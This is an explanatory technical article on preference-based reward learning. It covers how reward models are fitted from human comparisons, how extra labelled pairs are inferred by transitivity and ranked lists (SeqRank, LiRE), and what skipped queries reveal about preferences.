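# Inferring new comparisons from skipped queries and past choices in active preference learning

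## Learning from comparisons, and two meanings of query synthesis

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what people want from comparisons they make between examples of behaviour. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. From many such judgements, the system fits a function that scores how good any behaviour is. The robot or chatbot is then trained to score well on that function, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judgements are the expensive part, and one way to get more from them is to deduce or predict further comparisons from the answers people have given and the questions they declined to answer.

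### Why people compare instead of scoring

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would reward a well-scrambled egg. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that fails when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

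People can also judge what the robot does, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that they cannot reliably assign a success value to a single robot trajectory. Marking clips out of ten requires a consistent scale across hundreds of them, whereas a comparison requires only the two clips in view. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that language model developers also train mostly on relative judgements, and often keep ratings only as extra information.

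People compare segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Formally, a segment is a sequence of observations and actions, and in the 2017 experiments each was shown as a clip one to two seconds long. In language-model training, people compare whole texts instead, and "segment" covers those too. Christiano and colleagues gave people four possible responses: the first segment is better, the second is better, the two are equally good (a tie), or I can't compare them (a skip). They kept the first three and discarded the skips.

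### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each segment a number. For a robot clip the number is the sum of the rewards the model assigns to the individual steps. To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that turns two such numbers into a prediction about what a person will choose. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

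$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two segments. The predictions depend only on the difference between these rewards, so adding ten to every reward does not change any prediction. When the rewards are equal, each segment has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the difference grows, the probability that the segment with the higher reward is preferred rises towards one.

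Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers, and the usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair it is

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and one half for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all labelled pairs.

A reward model might give the three steps of segment A rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to 2.0, and the three steps of segment B rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.818. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.818, about 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.182, about 1.70, and training narrows the gap. A tie also narrows the gap, because the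 loss for a tie is smallest when the two sums are equal.

The force a strict answer exerts on the gap equals the probability the model had given to the other choice, which is 0.182 if the person chose A and 0.818 if the person chose B. A label that contradicts the model therefore moves the gap about four and a half times as strongly as a label that agrees. This is useful when the contradicting label is right but harmful when it is wrong.

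People sometimes make mistakes, but the plain formula gives almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.818 to 0.786. The prediction can never exceed 0.95, however wide the gap.

### Choosing what to ask

In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of two-second clips per task. They took three to five seconds on an average pair, so each task required between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. Comparing texts costs far more. Lambert counts a contract of about half a million dollars among the smaller ones for language-model preference data.

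The system also learns very little from each answer. A choice between two segments carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. (With four possible responses the maximum is two bits, which is one reason to be uneasy about discarding skips.) If the model already predicts the answer with near certainty, asking the person adds almost no information. Active querying addresses this by choosing the next question based on how much the system expects to learn from the answer.

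One way to do this is to use disagreement between models. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models, each to its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far. They then drew many candidate pairs, used every model to predict the winner of each, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some of their tasks.

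Biyik and colleagues instead maximise the information expected from the answer. They keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions and look for the question with the highest mutual information, which one can write as

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward function})\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the person's answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if we knew the true reward function. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the person's choice.

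Suppose only two reward functions remain possible and both are equally likely. On one question, the first predicts A with probability 0.9 and the second predicts A with probability 0.1. The answer has 1 bit of uncertainty overall, and 0.47 bits would remain if we knew which reward function was correct, so the question gives 0.53 bits of information about which one is correct. On another question, both predict A with probability 0.5. That answer is just as uncertain but gives no information, because both reward functions make the same prediction. A system that selects only for unpredictable answers will ask questions of this second kind. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticise a popular selection rule on these grounds, since it favours the pairs that are closest in reward and so hardest for a person to answer. People presumably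 skip many of these pairs.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that the choice of questions matters when rewards are weighted sums of known features. A learner who chooses the questions can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers. With randomly drawn pairs, this is impossible for many distributions of pairs, even when every answer is correct. Error-free answers to random pairs are enough for the easier goal of predicting the answers to more pairs from the same source.

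In active querying, the person has to wait while the computer works out the next question. Biyik and colleagues therefore select questions in batches of pairs that are informative and unlike one another. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also select batches, using optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing the measurements that will make an estimate most precise. Several people can then answer at the same time.

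### Constructing questions and inferring comparisons

In most of the literature, "query synthesis" refers to where a question comes from. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual division: a pool-based learner selects from a fixed stock of unlabelled examples, a stream-based learner selects from examples as they arrive, and a learner that uses query synthesis makes new examples. In all three, a person still supplies the label.

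Their own algorithm shows how this works for model predictive control, a technique in which a controller solves a fresh optimisation problem at every time step. The algorithm picks a starting state unlike those already in the data. It generates one trajectory from that state with a controller drawn at random from a collection, and another with the controller it has learned so far. Then it asks the person which is better. Both trajectories must begin in the same state, because otherwise the comparison can be worthless. A system already sitting at its target will beat any trajectory that has to travel there, and the person's verdict says nothing about how well the second one travelled. (Christiano and colleagues did compare clips with different starting points, and their method coped.)

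*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Info-Synth, a method that calculates the best question directly. Info-Synth represents a person's taste as a point in a space of items, and the closer an item is to that point, the more the person likes it. The method places two items on opposite sides of its current estimate of the point, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. It calculates the distance between the items separately. The best distance is moderate, because people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have too little in common to compare. If the person can only judge items from an existing collection, the method then finds an available pair close to the ideal one.

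That concern with distance relates to an old objection to constructed questions, that a computer may compose one that is informative in theory but meaningless to the person answering it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent behaves poorly early in training and a question built from its behaviour may ask a person to compare a terrible trajectory with an irrelevant one. According to Biyik and colleagues, earlier methods that built their questions from the continuous space of states and actions were also extremely slow. Participants in one user study complained about the speed too.

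Query synthesis can also mean that the system adds a labelled pair to its training data without asking anyone. The simplest case relies on transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, builds a method on this assumption and describes the extra pairs as additional "queries", although no person ever sees them. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey lists the method under query generation, so the two meanings are easily confused. Clearer names are "constructing questions" for the first practice and "inferring comparisons" for the second. An asked pair is then one that the system put to a person, whether the person answered or skipped it, and an inferred pair is one that received its label without going to a person. The old objection matters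 less for inferred pairs because nobody has to make sense of them, but this also means that nobody can point out when a comparison is nonsense.

### More labels per answer

Hwang and colleagues measure the gain by feedback efficiency, which is the number of labelled pairs, both asked and inferred, divided by the number of human answers. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a second measure, sample diversity, which is the number of different segments divided by the number of human answers. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a system can only infer a comparison between segments that people have already compared with something else.

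The table shows what 573 answers yield under three schemes. Choi and colleagues' sorting procedure needs at most that many answers to put 100 segments in order. It finds each new segment's place by binary search. The figures for Hwang and colleagues are averages for the simpler of their two schemes.

| Use of 573 answers | Segments | Labelled pairs | Feedback efficiency | Sample diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
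| Unrelated pairs, no inference | 1,146 | 573 | 1 | 2 |
| Each new segment against the previous one (Hwang and colleagues) | 574 | about 797 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| One ranked list (Choi and colleagues) | 100 | 4,950 | 8.6 | 0.17 |

The ranked list yields more than eight times as many labels as asking about unrelated pairs, but those labels cover fewer than a tenth as many segments. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how varied behaviour is in the task, because even a thorough ranking of 100 clips helps little if the agent later does something unlike any of them.

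The extra labels also rest on assumptions about how people choose. Besides transitivity, Hwang and colleagues assume completeness, meaning that a person always prefers one of any two segments. Choi and colleagues loosen this to allow ties, and they concede that transitivity may fail in practice. Neither version accounts for skipped queries. If each of the 573 answers was a choice between two segments, the 4,950 labels still contain at most 573 bits of information from the person. Any further information comes from the assumptions. Unless it is modified, the cross-entropy loss gives inferred labels the same weight as labels the person supplied.

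## Deducing comparisons from past choices

A program finds every pair that follows by transitivity from a person's answers by storing the answers in a preference graph. Each segment is a point, and each strict answer is an arrow from the better segment to the worse one. Wherever a chain of arrows connects two segments, the program adds a direct arrow from the first to the last, if there isn't one already. Once no more arrows can be added, the result is the transitive closure of the original graph. The added arrows are the inferred pairs, which go into the training data along with the pairs the person was asked about.

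### How much one answer can add

Suppose a person says that segment A is better than segment B. Then A and every segment above it in the graph must be better than B and every segment below it. If *a* segments lie above A and *b* segments lie below B, the answer establishes (a + 1)(b + 1) pairs, minus any already in the graph. When nobody has compared either segment before, *a* and *b* are both zero, and the answer establishes only the pair itself. With three segments above A and four below B, one answer can establish twenty pairs.

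Hwang and colleagues assume completeness, which guarantees that every question produces an arrow. Choi and colleagues put tied segments in the same place in the graph. They assume that ties carry over, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Together with the transitivity of strict preferences, this implies that if A ties with B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If A tied with C, B would also tie with C. If C were better than A, B would be better than A. Both contradict what the person said.

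Pairs drawn at random from a large collection yield almost no inferences. If we draw 500 random pairs from a pool of 100,000 segments, any two of those pairs have about 4 chances in 100,000 of sharing a segment. There are about 125,000 ways to pick two pairs out of 500, so we can expect about five cases of sharing. A shared segment allows an inference only if it won one comparison and lost the other. If A beats both B and C, for example, we learn nothing about how B compares with C. The shared segment ranks between the other two only a third of the time, so 500 answers give one or two inferred pairs in total. With a pool of 1,000 segments, 500 answers would give well over a hundred.

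To infer new comparisons, a system must therefore reuse segments from earlier queries. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) store the answers as a graph, and whenever the agent produces a new trajectory, they ask a person to compare it with a few earlier ones picked at random. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to fit one number to each trajectory, rather than adding inferred pairs. The resulting order is transitive, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. SeqRank (Hwang and colleagues) and LiRE (Choi and colleagues) write out the implied pairs. How many pairs they get depends on which earlier segment each new one is compared with.

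### SeqRank: comparing with the last segment or the best one

In each round of SeqRank (Hwang et al., 2023), the system draws segments at random and introduces them one at a time. The person compares each segment after the first with one that has already appeared, so N answers involve N + 1 segments.

In the sequential version, each new segment is compared with the one just before it. As long as each new segment is better than the last, the answers form a rising chain, and the order of every pair in the chain can be deduced. The same is true of a falling chain. The deduction stops when the direction changes, because the segment at the turn either beat both its neighbours or lost to both, which leaves the order of those neighbours unknown. Long chains are rare, since k segments in a row form a single chain with probability 2/k!, which is 1/3 for three segments and 1/12 for four.

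Hwang and colleagues calculate that N answers produce about 1.392(N − 0.324) labelled pairs on average. This is slightly too low. Among N + 1 segments there are N + 2 − k runs of k neighbours, so adding up the probabilities gives

$$\sum_{k=2}^{N+1} (N+2-k)\,\frac{2}{k!} \approx 1.437N - 0.563$$

For four segments the sum is 3.75, as listing all 24 possible orders confirms. The recurrence behind the published figure gives 3.72 because it treats the segments after a turn as a fresh random sample. A segment where a fall turns into a rise is more likely than average to be poor, so the rise tends to last a little longer than it would from a fresh start. The error is only about 3%.

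In the root version, each newcomer meets the best segment so far. If the newcomer loses, the answer adds one pair. If it wins, it must be better than everything that came before, and the answer adds a pair with every earlier segment. The nth segment is the best so far with probability 1/n, and then it adds n − 1 pairs. Its average contribution is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = 2 - \frac{2}{n}$$

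Summing this from the second segment to the last gives the published formula for the expected number of pairs:

$$2\left(N + 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N+1}\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The yield approaches two pairs per answer, but slowly. It is 1.57 for nine answers and 1.92 for a hundred.

Both formulas are averages over random orders, and individual results vary a lot. In either version, if the person happens to see the segments from worst to best, N answers establish all N(N + 1)/2 pairs. At the other extreme, the answers yield no inferred pairs. In the root version this happens when the best segment comes first, because every later segment loses to it.

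Hwang and colleagues illustrate the two versions with ten segments, whose rewards, in the order the person sees them, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. In the sequential version, the answers go up, down, up, then down three times, then up three times. This makes three short chains (2 and 5, 5 and 1, 1 and 8) with one pair each, and two longer chains (8, 6, 4, 3 and 3, 7, 9, 10) with six pairs each. The nine answers therefore give 15 pairs, six of them inferred. The graph has no arrow between 10 and 8 because no chain connects them.

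The root version goes as follows.

| Newcomer's reward | Best so far | Pairs added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 26 |

Nine answers give 26 pairs in this order, compared with an average of about 14 over all orders of ten segments. This order is favorable because the two best segments come last and together add 17 of the 26 pairs. The sequential version's 15 pairs are also a little above its average of about 12.

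### LiRE: building a ranked list

The root version finds the best segment but leaves much of the rest unordered. In the example, the segments with rewards 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 have all lost to the one with reward 8, but the graph contains no comparisons among them. LiRE (Choi et al., 2024) orders all the segments.

The list begins with one random segment. To place each new segment, the system asks the person to compare it with a segment from the middle of the list. If the new segment is better, it belongs in the upper half, and the next question is about the middle of that half. The search ends when only one place remains, or when the person judges the two segments equal, in which case the new segment joins the other's group. In the ten-segment example above, the list contains segments with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 when the segment with reward 7 arrives. The person compares the new segment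 with 4, then 6, then 8, and these three answers determine how it compares with all seven segments in the list, placing it between 6 and 8.

At the end, the system uses the list to label every pair. Two segments from different groups get a strict label, and two from the same group get a tie. Sorting the ten segments in this order takes 24 answers and yields labels for all 45 pairs. No order takes more than 25 answers.

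Merge sort or quicksort would also produce a full ranked list, but Choi and colleagues chose binary insertion because it is more efficient when part of the list already exists. They wanted a full list mainly to learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction. If the list runs A, B, C from worst to best, C must be further above A than above B. A reward model trained on all three pairs can learn this, even though the person never said how much better anything was.

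Each new segment takes more answers to place than the last, because the list keeps growing. Choi and colleagues therefore limit the number of answers per list, usually to 100, and then start a new list. If all answers are strict, 500 answers in one list sort about 95 segments and yield about 4,500 labeled pairs. Split across five lists, the same 500 answers sort about 140 segments but yield only about 1,900 pairs, because the system cannot compare segments in different lists.

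### Why ties raise the yield

Choi and colleagues measured these quantities on eight robot-arm tasks, with a simulated teacher that answered from the true rewards. LiRE produced 11.3 labelled pairs and used 0.47 segments per answer, compared with 2.2 pairs and 1.0 segments for SeqRank. LiRE's figures were the same with budgets of 500 and 1,000 answers, because a larger budget only adds more lists of the same kind.

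Because of ties, both methods labelled far more pairs than strict answers would allow. A hundred strict answers sort only about 28 segments on average, which gives 378 pairs, or 3.8 per answer. The simulated teacher called a tie whenever the rewards of two segments differed by less than 12.5, on a scale that runs up to 250. A tie ends the search immediately and adds a segment to the list without adding a new group. In the experiment, 100 answers placed about 47 segments in only about nine groups, which gives about 1,080 pairs.

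Ties probably explain SeqRank's 2.2 as well, although Choi and colleagues give no reason for the gap between this and the theoretical 1.392. A tie does not break a chain, so a teacher who misses small differences produces more labels. Suppose the teacher sees four segments and says that the second is better than the first, the third ties with the second, and the fourth is better than the third. These three answers determine all six pairs. If the teacher had noticed that the third was slightly worse than the second, the direction would have changed twice, and the three answers would have given only three pairs.

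If a teacher called every comparison a tie, LiRE could place 101 segments with 100 answers. This would produce 5,050 labelled pairs, more than fifty per answer, but none would show that one segment is better than another. Choi and colleagues indeed found that LiRE performed worse when they raised the threshold for ties.

The threshold also means that ties are not always transitive. If three segments are worth 100, 110 and 120, the teacher would judge the first and second as tied, and the second and third as tied, but would prefer the third to the first. If the second segment is already in the list and the other two both join its group, the list wrongly records the first and third as tied.

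### Labels, information and variety

The trade-off between extra labels and variety of segments depends on the length of the session. With 25 answers, SeqRank's root version produces about 44 labelled pairs on average and covers 26 segments, while a ranked list produces 45 pairs but covers only ten segments. The ranked list produces many more pairs only in longer sessions. With 100 answers, it produces about twice as many as the root version, but covers about a quarter as many segments.

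The table compares five schemes after 100 answers and shows that more labels do not always mean more information from the person. It assumes that every answer is strict and correct, that the segments arrive in random order, and that the system starts with no knowledge of their rewards. The last column shows how much information the answers contain about how the segments compare.

| Scheme | Segments | Labelled pairs | Information (bits) |
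|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Each against the previous one | 101 | 143 | about 90 |
| Each against the best so far | 101 | 192 | about 21 |
| Each against one fixed random segment | 101 | 1,750 | about 75 |
| One ranked list | 28 | 378 | about 98 |

The fourth scheme belongs to neither SeqRank nor LiRE. It is the first step of quicksort, and it shows how easy it is to produce labels in bulk. Every segment that beats the fixed one must be better than every segment that loses to it. If 60 win and 40 lose, that gives 2,400 inferred pairs on top of the 100 asked ones. Averaged over all possible choices of the fixed segment, N answers give N + N(N − 1)/6 pairs. This is nine times as many labels as the root version gives for the same number of answers and segments. But the labels only repeat which segments beat the fixed one and which lose to it, so the order within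 each group remains unknown.

The root version gives the least information, even though it produces more labels than the sequential one, because its answers become easy to predict as the session goes on. The tenth segment has a one-in-ten chance of beating the best so far, so the answer carries 0.47 bits. By the hundredth segment, the chance is one in a hundred and the answer carries only 0.08 bits. Answers in shorter rounds are more informative on average. In the ten-segment example, the nine answers carry an average total of 6.2 bits, or about 0.69 each. Binary search avoids this problem by always asking about the middle of the remaining places, where both answers are about equally likely.

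The designer therefore chooses how to spread a limited amount of information across segments. A ranked list gives about 3.5 bits on each of 28 segments and shows exactly where each one ranks. Comparing everything with one fixed segment gives less than one bit on each of 101 segments and shows roughly which are good and which are bad. Unrelated pairs give half a bit on each of 200 segments. Wider coverage is better for tasks with varied behaviour, but a fine ordering is more valuable if the agent already behaves reasonably well and has to choose between similar options.

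Some bits of information are also more useful than others for training an agent. Hwang and colleagues got better agents from the root version than from the sequential one, even though the root version's answers are predictable. One possible reason is that every question in the root version involves the best segment found so far, and identifying the best behaviour is more useful for training than ranking two bad attempts. People also found it convenient to judge each segment against their current favourite.

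A system that already has a reward model could raise the yield further by sorting the segments by predicted reward and asking the person to compare neighbours. If every answer agreed with the prediction, N answers would establish the complete ranking of N + 1 segments, and therefore all N(N + 1)/2 pairs. Most of the information in those labels would then come from the model, and the person would only be confirming it.

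### What later work has changed

SeqRank and LiRE both assume that the system can choose which segments to compare, so they are of little use for comparisons already collected from unrelated pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by ranking the comparisons instead of the segments. It sorts answers by how strong each preference seems to be, using signals such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when the difference is clear. Because some people are slower than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from the same person.

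Knowing the strength of preferences allows inferences that transitivity alone does not. If a person prefers A to both B and C, those two preferences do not determine how B ranks against C in a preference graph. But if the person strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues train the reward model to give larger differences to stronger preferences, so the comparison between B and C follows from the rewards without being added as an extra label. In tests on artificial data, their method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the ordinary Bradley–Terry approach to reach the same performance.

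In language-model training, the graph often comes from automatic checks rather than being deduced from pairwise answers. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model write several answers to the same question and sort them into groups by quality, for instance by whether the final result is correct. Each answer then has an arrow to every answer in a lower group. If three of eight answers are correct, eight checks produce fifteen arrows. LiRE adds a tie label for each pair in the same group, but Liu and colleagues draw no arrow between them, so the training does not push their scores together. They also group answers that they cannot compare, such as two programs that pass equally many tests but not the same ones. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that two answers are equally good or that there is no basis for ranking them.

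Another way to get many pairs from one query is to ask for a ranking directly. Hwang and colleagues decided against asking people for rankings because they considered it hard to keep several clips in mind at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) replace the person with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. It ranks three, four or five images of a robot's progress in one request, which gives three, six or ten pairs. Sorting five images by pairwise questions could take up to eight requests. Both measures rise with list length, because a longer list contains more images as well as more pairs. The model's ability to judge the images limits this approach, since a longer list is more likely to include images that look almost the same. Katkuri and colleagues found no single list length that was best for every task.

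The best sorting method can also change when a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. A person building a LiRE list has to answer the questions one after another, since each question depends on the previous answer, and several people can work at the same time only on separate lists. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) studies sorting with language models that rank documents by comparing them in pairs. It counts calls to the model instead of comparisons, which makes quicksort a natural choice because quicksort compares many items with the same fixed one, and a computer can process those comparisons in a single batch. The paper warns that sorting works best when the judgements are transitive, and that language models are often inconsistent about documents of nearly equal quality.

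Inconsistent answers are a problem for any sorting method, because one wrong answer can send a segment to the wrong half of the list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated a noisy judge comparing 100 items. When two items were equally good, the judge was equally likely to pick the first, pick the second or call a tie. A ranking method based on quicksort did so much worse than the alternatives that the paper leaves it out of its charts. The methods that did well with few comparisons pair items over several rounds, as in a chess tournament, and adjust every item's score after each round. A later answer can then correct an earlier mistake, which binary insertion does not allow once it has placed a segment.

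The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) keeps the sorting algorithm but bases each comparison on many human judgements. It ranks language models, and people judge their responses to different prompts until one model is clearly ahead. If one model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, and both prompts count equally, its overall win rate is 75%. The closer this rate is to 50%, the more judgements it takes to establish which model is better. Sorting still saves comparisons, but each comparison now requires several judgements, so each judgement yields fewer labelled pairs.

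Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, reduce the number of human answers needed without inferring any comparisons. Their system first learns a compact description of where each action tends to lead from a large set of unlabelled behaviour. It then uses human comparisons only to find one direction in the space of these descriptions, which usually means fitting a few hundred numbers instead of training a reward network from scratch.

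## What a skipped query means and what can be deduced from it

SeqRank and LiRE need the person to answer every question with a choice or a tie. People also skip questions, and most systems discard those questions. Some skips imply new comparisons, but which comparisons depends on why the person skipped.

### Four reasons to skip

A person comparing clips of a robot learning to walk might skip a pair for several reasons. The two clips might look almost the same. The robot might fall over at once in both, so neither shows anything worth rewarding. One clip might show a fast, reckless walk and the other a slow, steady one, and the person can't decide how much safety to give up for speed. Or the camera might hide the robot's feet, so the person can't tell which walk is better but would know if they saw more.

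The last two cases can both feel like "I don't know", but philosophers separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies gaps in a person's preferences by how the person could fill them. If the person only lacks information or hasn't thought about the question, there is one way to fill the gap, and a longer clip or a second look may help them find it. Sometimes there are several ways, and which one the person will arrive at isn't determined in advance. Sometimes there is no way, because the person can't put the advantages of the two options on the same scale, and more information wouldn't help. One of the entry's examples is someone who can't say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

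A single skip button records all these cases the same way. Researchers who model skips have usually picked one reason for skipping and written a formula for it.

### How researchers model skips

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for preference-based learning with simulated teachers that imitate human faults. The teacher adds up the true rewards in segments A and B to get u(A) and u(B). It skips the pair if

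$$\max\left(u(A), u(B)\right) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

Otherwise, it calls a tie if

$$\left|u(A) - u(B)\right| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$$

The skip formula describes a pair in which both segments are poor, and the tie formula describes a pair that is too alike. The program checks for a skip first, so it skips two segments that are both poor and alike. If neither condition holds, it picks a winner. Depending on the settings, this choice is always correct, follows the noisy Bradley–Terry rule, or is wrong a fixed share of the time.

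Rewards run on different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here H is the number of steps in a segment, T is the number of steps in an episode, and R_avg is the agent's average reward per episode. The threshold is therefore a tenth of the agent's current average reward per segment. If an agent gets a reward of 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, the average reward for a 50-step segment is 20, and the teacher skips pairs in which both segments have rewards below 2. When the agent improves to 800 per episode, the threshold rises to 4.

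On a difficult task with a four-legged walking robot, Lee and colleagues found that a teacher who skipped or called ties was more useful than one who always gave a correct choice. They describe the skipped pairs as similar behaviours, although their formula for skipping only checks that both segments are poor. The learning algorithms coped fairly well with skips and ties but often did badly when the teacher gave wrong labels. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring anything from skips, since a bad inference adds wrong labels, whereas discarding a skip only wastes one question.

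*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) gives another formula for people who cannot tell, but for a different type of question. A person sees two ways a simulated car might drive and says which is better. The person is then asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for that preference, and can answer "I don't know" here.

In their model, a feature's contribution is its weight in the person's reward multiplied by how much the two trajectories differ in it. The larger the contribution, the more likely the person is to name that feature. With n features, the person says "I don't know" when these probabilities are all nearly equal:

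$$\left|P(f) - \frac{1}{n}\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every feature } f$$

The driving task has seven features. If ε is 0.05, the person skips when every feature has a probability between about 0.09 and 0.19. The system then ignores the feature question and learns only from the comparison. It also uses the formula in advance to avoid feature questions that the person would probably skip.

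The system could learn from this skip. Suppose only speed and distance matter, and the two trajectories differ by two units of speed and one unit of distance. If the person cannot name the more important feature, the two differences must matter about equally to them, so a unit of distance must matter about twice as much as a unit of speed.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, do learn from this kind of response. They let people call two robot trajectories "About Equal" and add a minimum perceivable difference δ to the Bradley–Terry model:

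$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

$$P(\text{About Equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(A \succ B)\, P(B \succ A)$$

When δ is zero, the person never says "About Equal" and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When δ is 1 and the rewards are equal, the person says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. With the same δ, if A's reward is higher by 3, they pick A 88% of the time, say "About Equal" 10% of the time and pick B 2% of the time.

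Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used 100 simulated people to compare a system that learned from "About Equal" responses with one that discarded them. Learning from these responses gave better results in driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm, but made very little difference in a simple linear system. In another test, each simulated person had a different δ, which the system had to estimate along with the reward. Giving the system δ helped, but even without it, the system learned faster than one that forced people to choose.

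Discarding skips is still the usual practice. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) does so with simulated users who have different tastes in how a robot should move. Its program produces no label when both segments fall below a tenth of the user's average.

Other work tries to prevent skips by asking better questions. *S-EPOA* (2024) learns a variety of behaviours without human feedback, then uses them to select pairs that people can tell apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories counts as a perfect question under one popular selection rule. When they selected questions by expected information instead, participants saw fewer pairs that they could not tell apart.

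Choosing good questions will not eliminate these responses. Lee and colleagues used a teacher that could call ties, and it called more of them on pairs the reward model was least sure of than on random pairs. The agents trained on the uncertain pairs still performed better, because the remaining answers were more informative.

No published method appears to deduce strict comparisons from skips. CLARIFY, for instance, trains on skipped pairs to learn which segments people find hard to tell apart. The deductions below follow from the theory of choice, and nobody seems to have tested them in reward learning.

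### Skips between segments that are too alike

Let u(x) be how good segment x is to the person, and let d be their discrimination threshold, the smallest difference they can notice. They choose x over y only if u(x) is greater than u(y) + d. If neither segment beats the other by more than d, they skip. Calling such a pair a tie gives the same information, so what follows applies to those ties too.

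*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) works out the mathematics of preferences like these. If one item is preferred to another only when its value is higher by more than a threshold, the resulting ordering is a semiorder. Unlike ties in an ordinary ranking, but like LiRE's ties, being too alike to rank is not transitive: A and B can be too alike, and B and C too alike, even though A is preferred to C.

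Although two skips in a row give no order, a skip combined with choices often does. There are three basic rules.

1. If the person chooses x over y and skips y and z, then x is better than z. The choice means that u(x) > u(y) + d, and the skip means that u(z) ≤ u(y) + d. Therefore u(x) > u(z).

2. If the person chooses x over y, skips y and z, and chooses z over w, then they would choose x over w. The three responses give

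$$u(x) > u(y) + d \ge u(z) > u(w) + d$$

3. If the person chooses x over y and y over z, and skips w and x, then they would choose w over z. The three responses give

$$u(w) \ge u(x) - d > u(y) > u(z) + d$$

All three also hold when the preference is reversed. For example, if the person chooses y over x and skips the query comparing y and z, then z is better than x.

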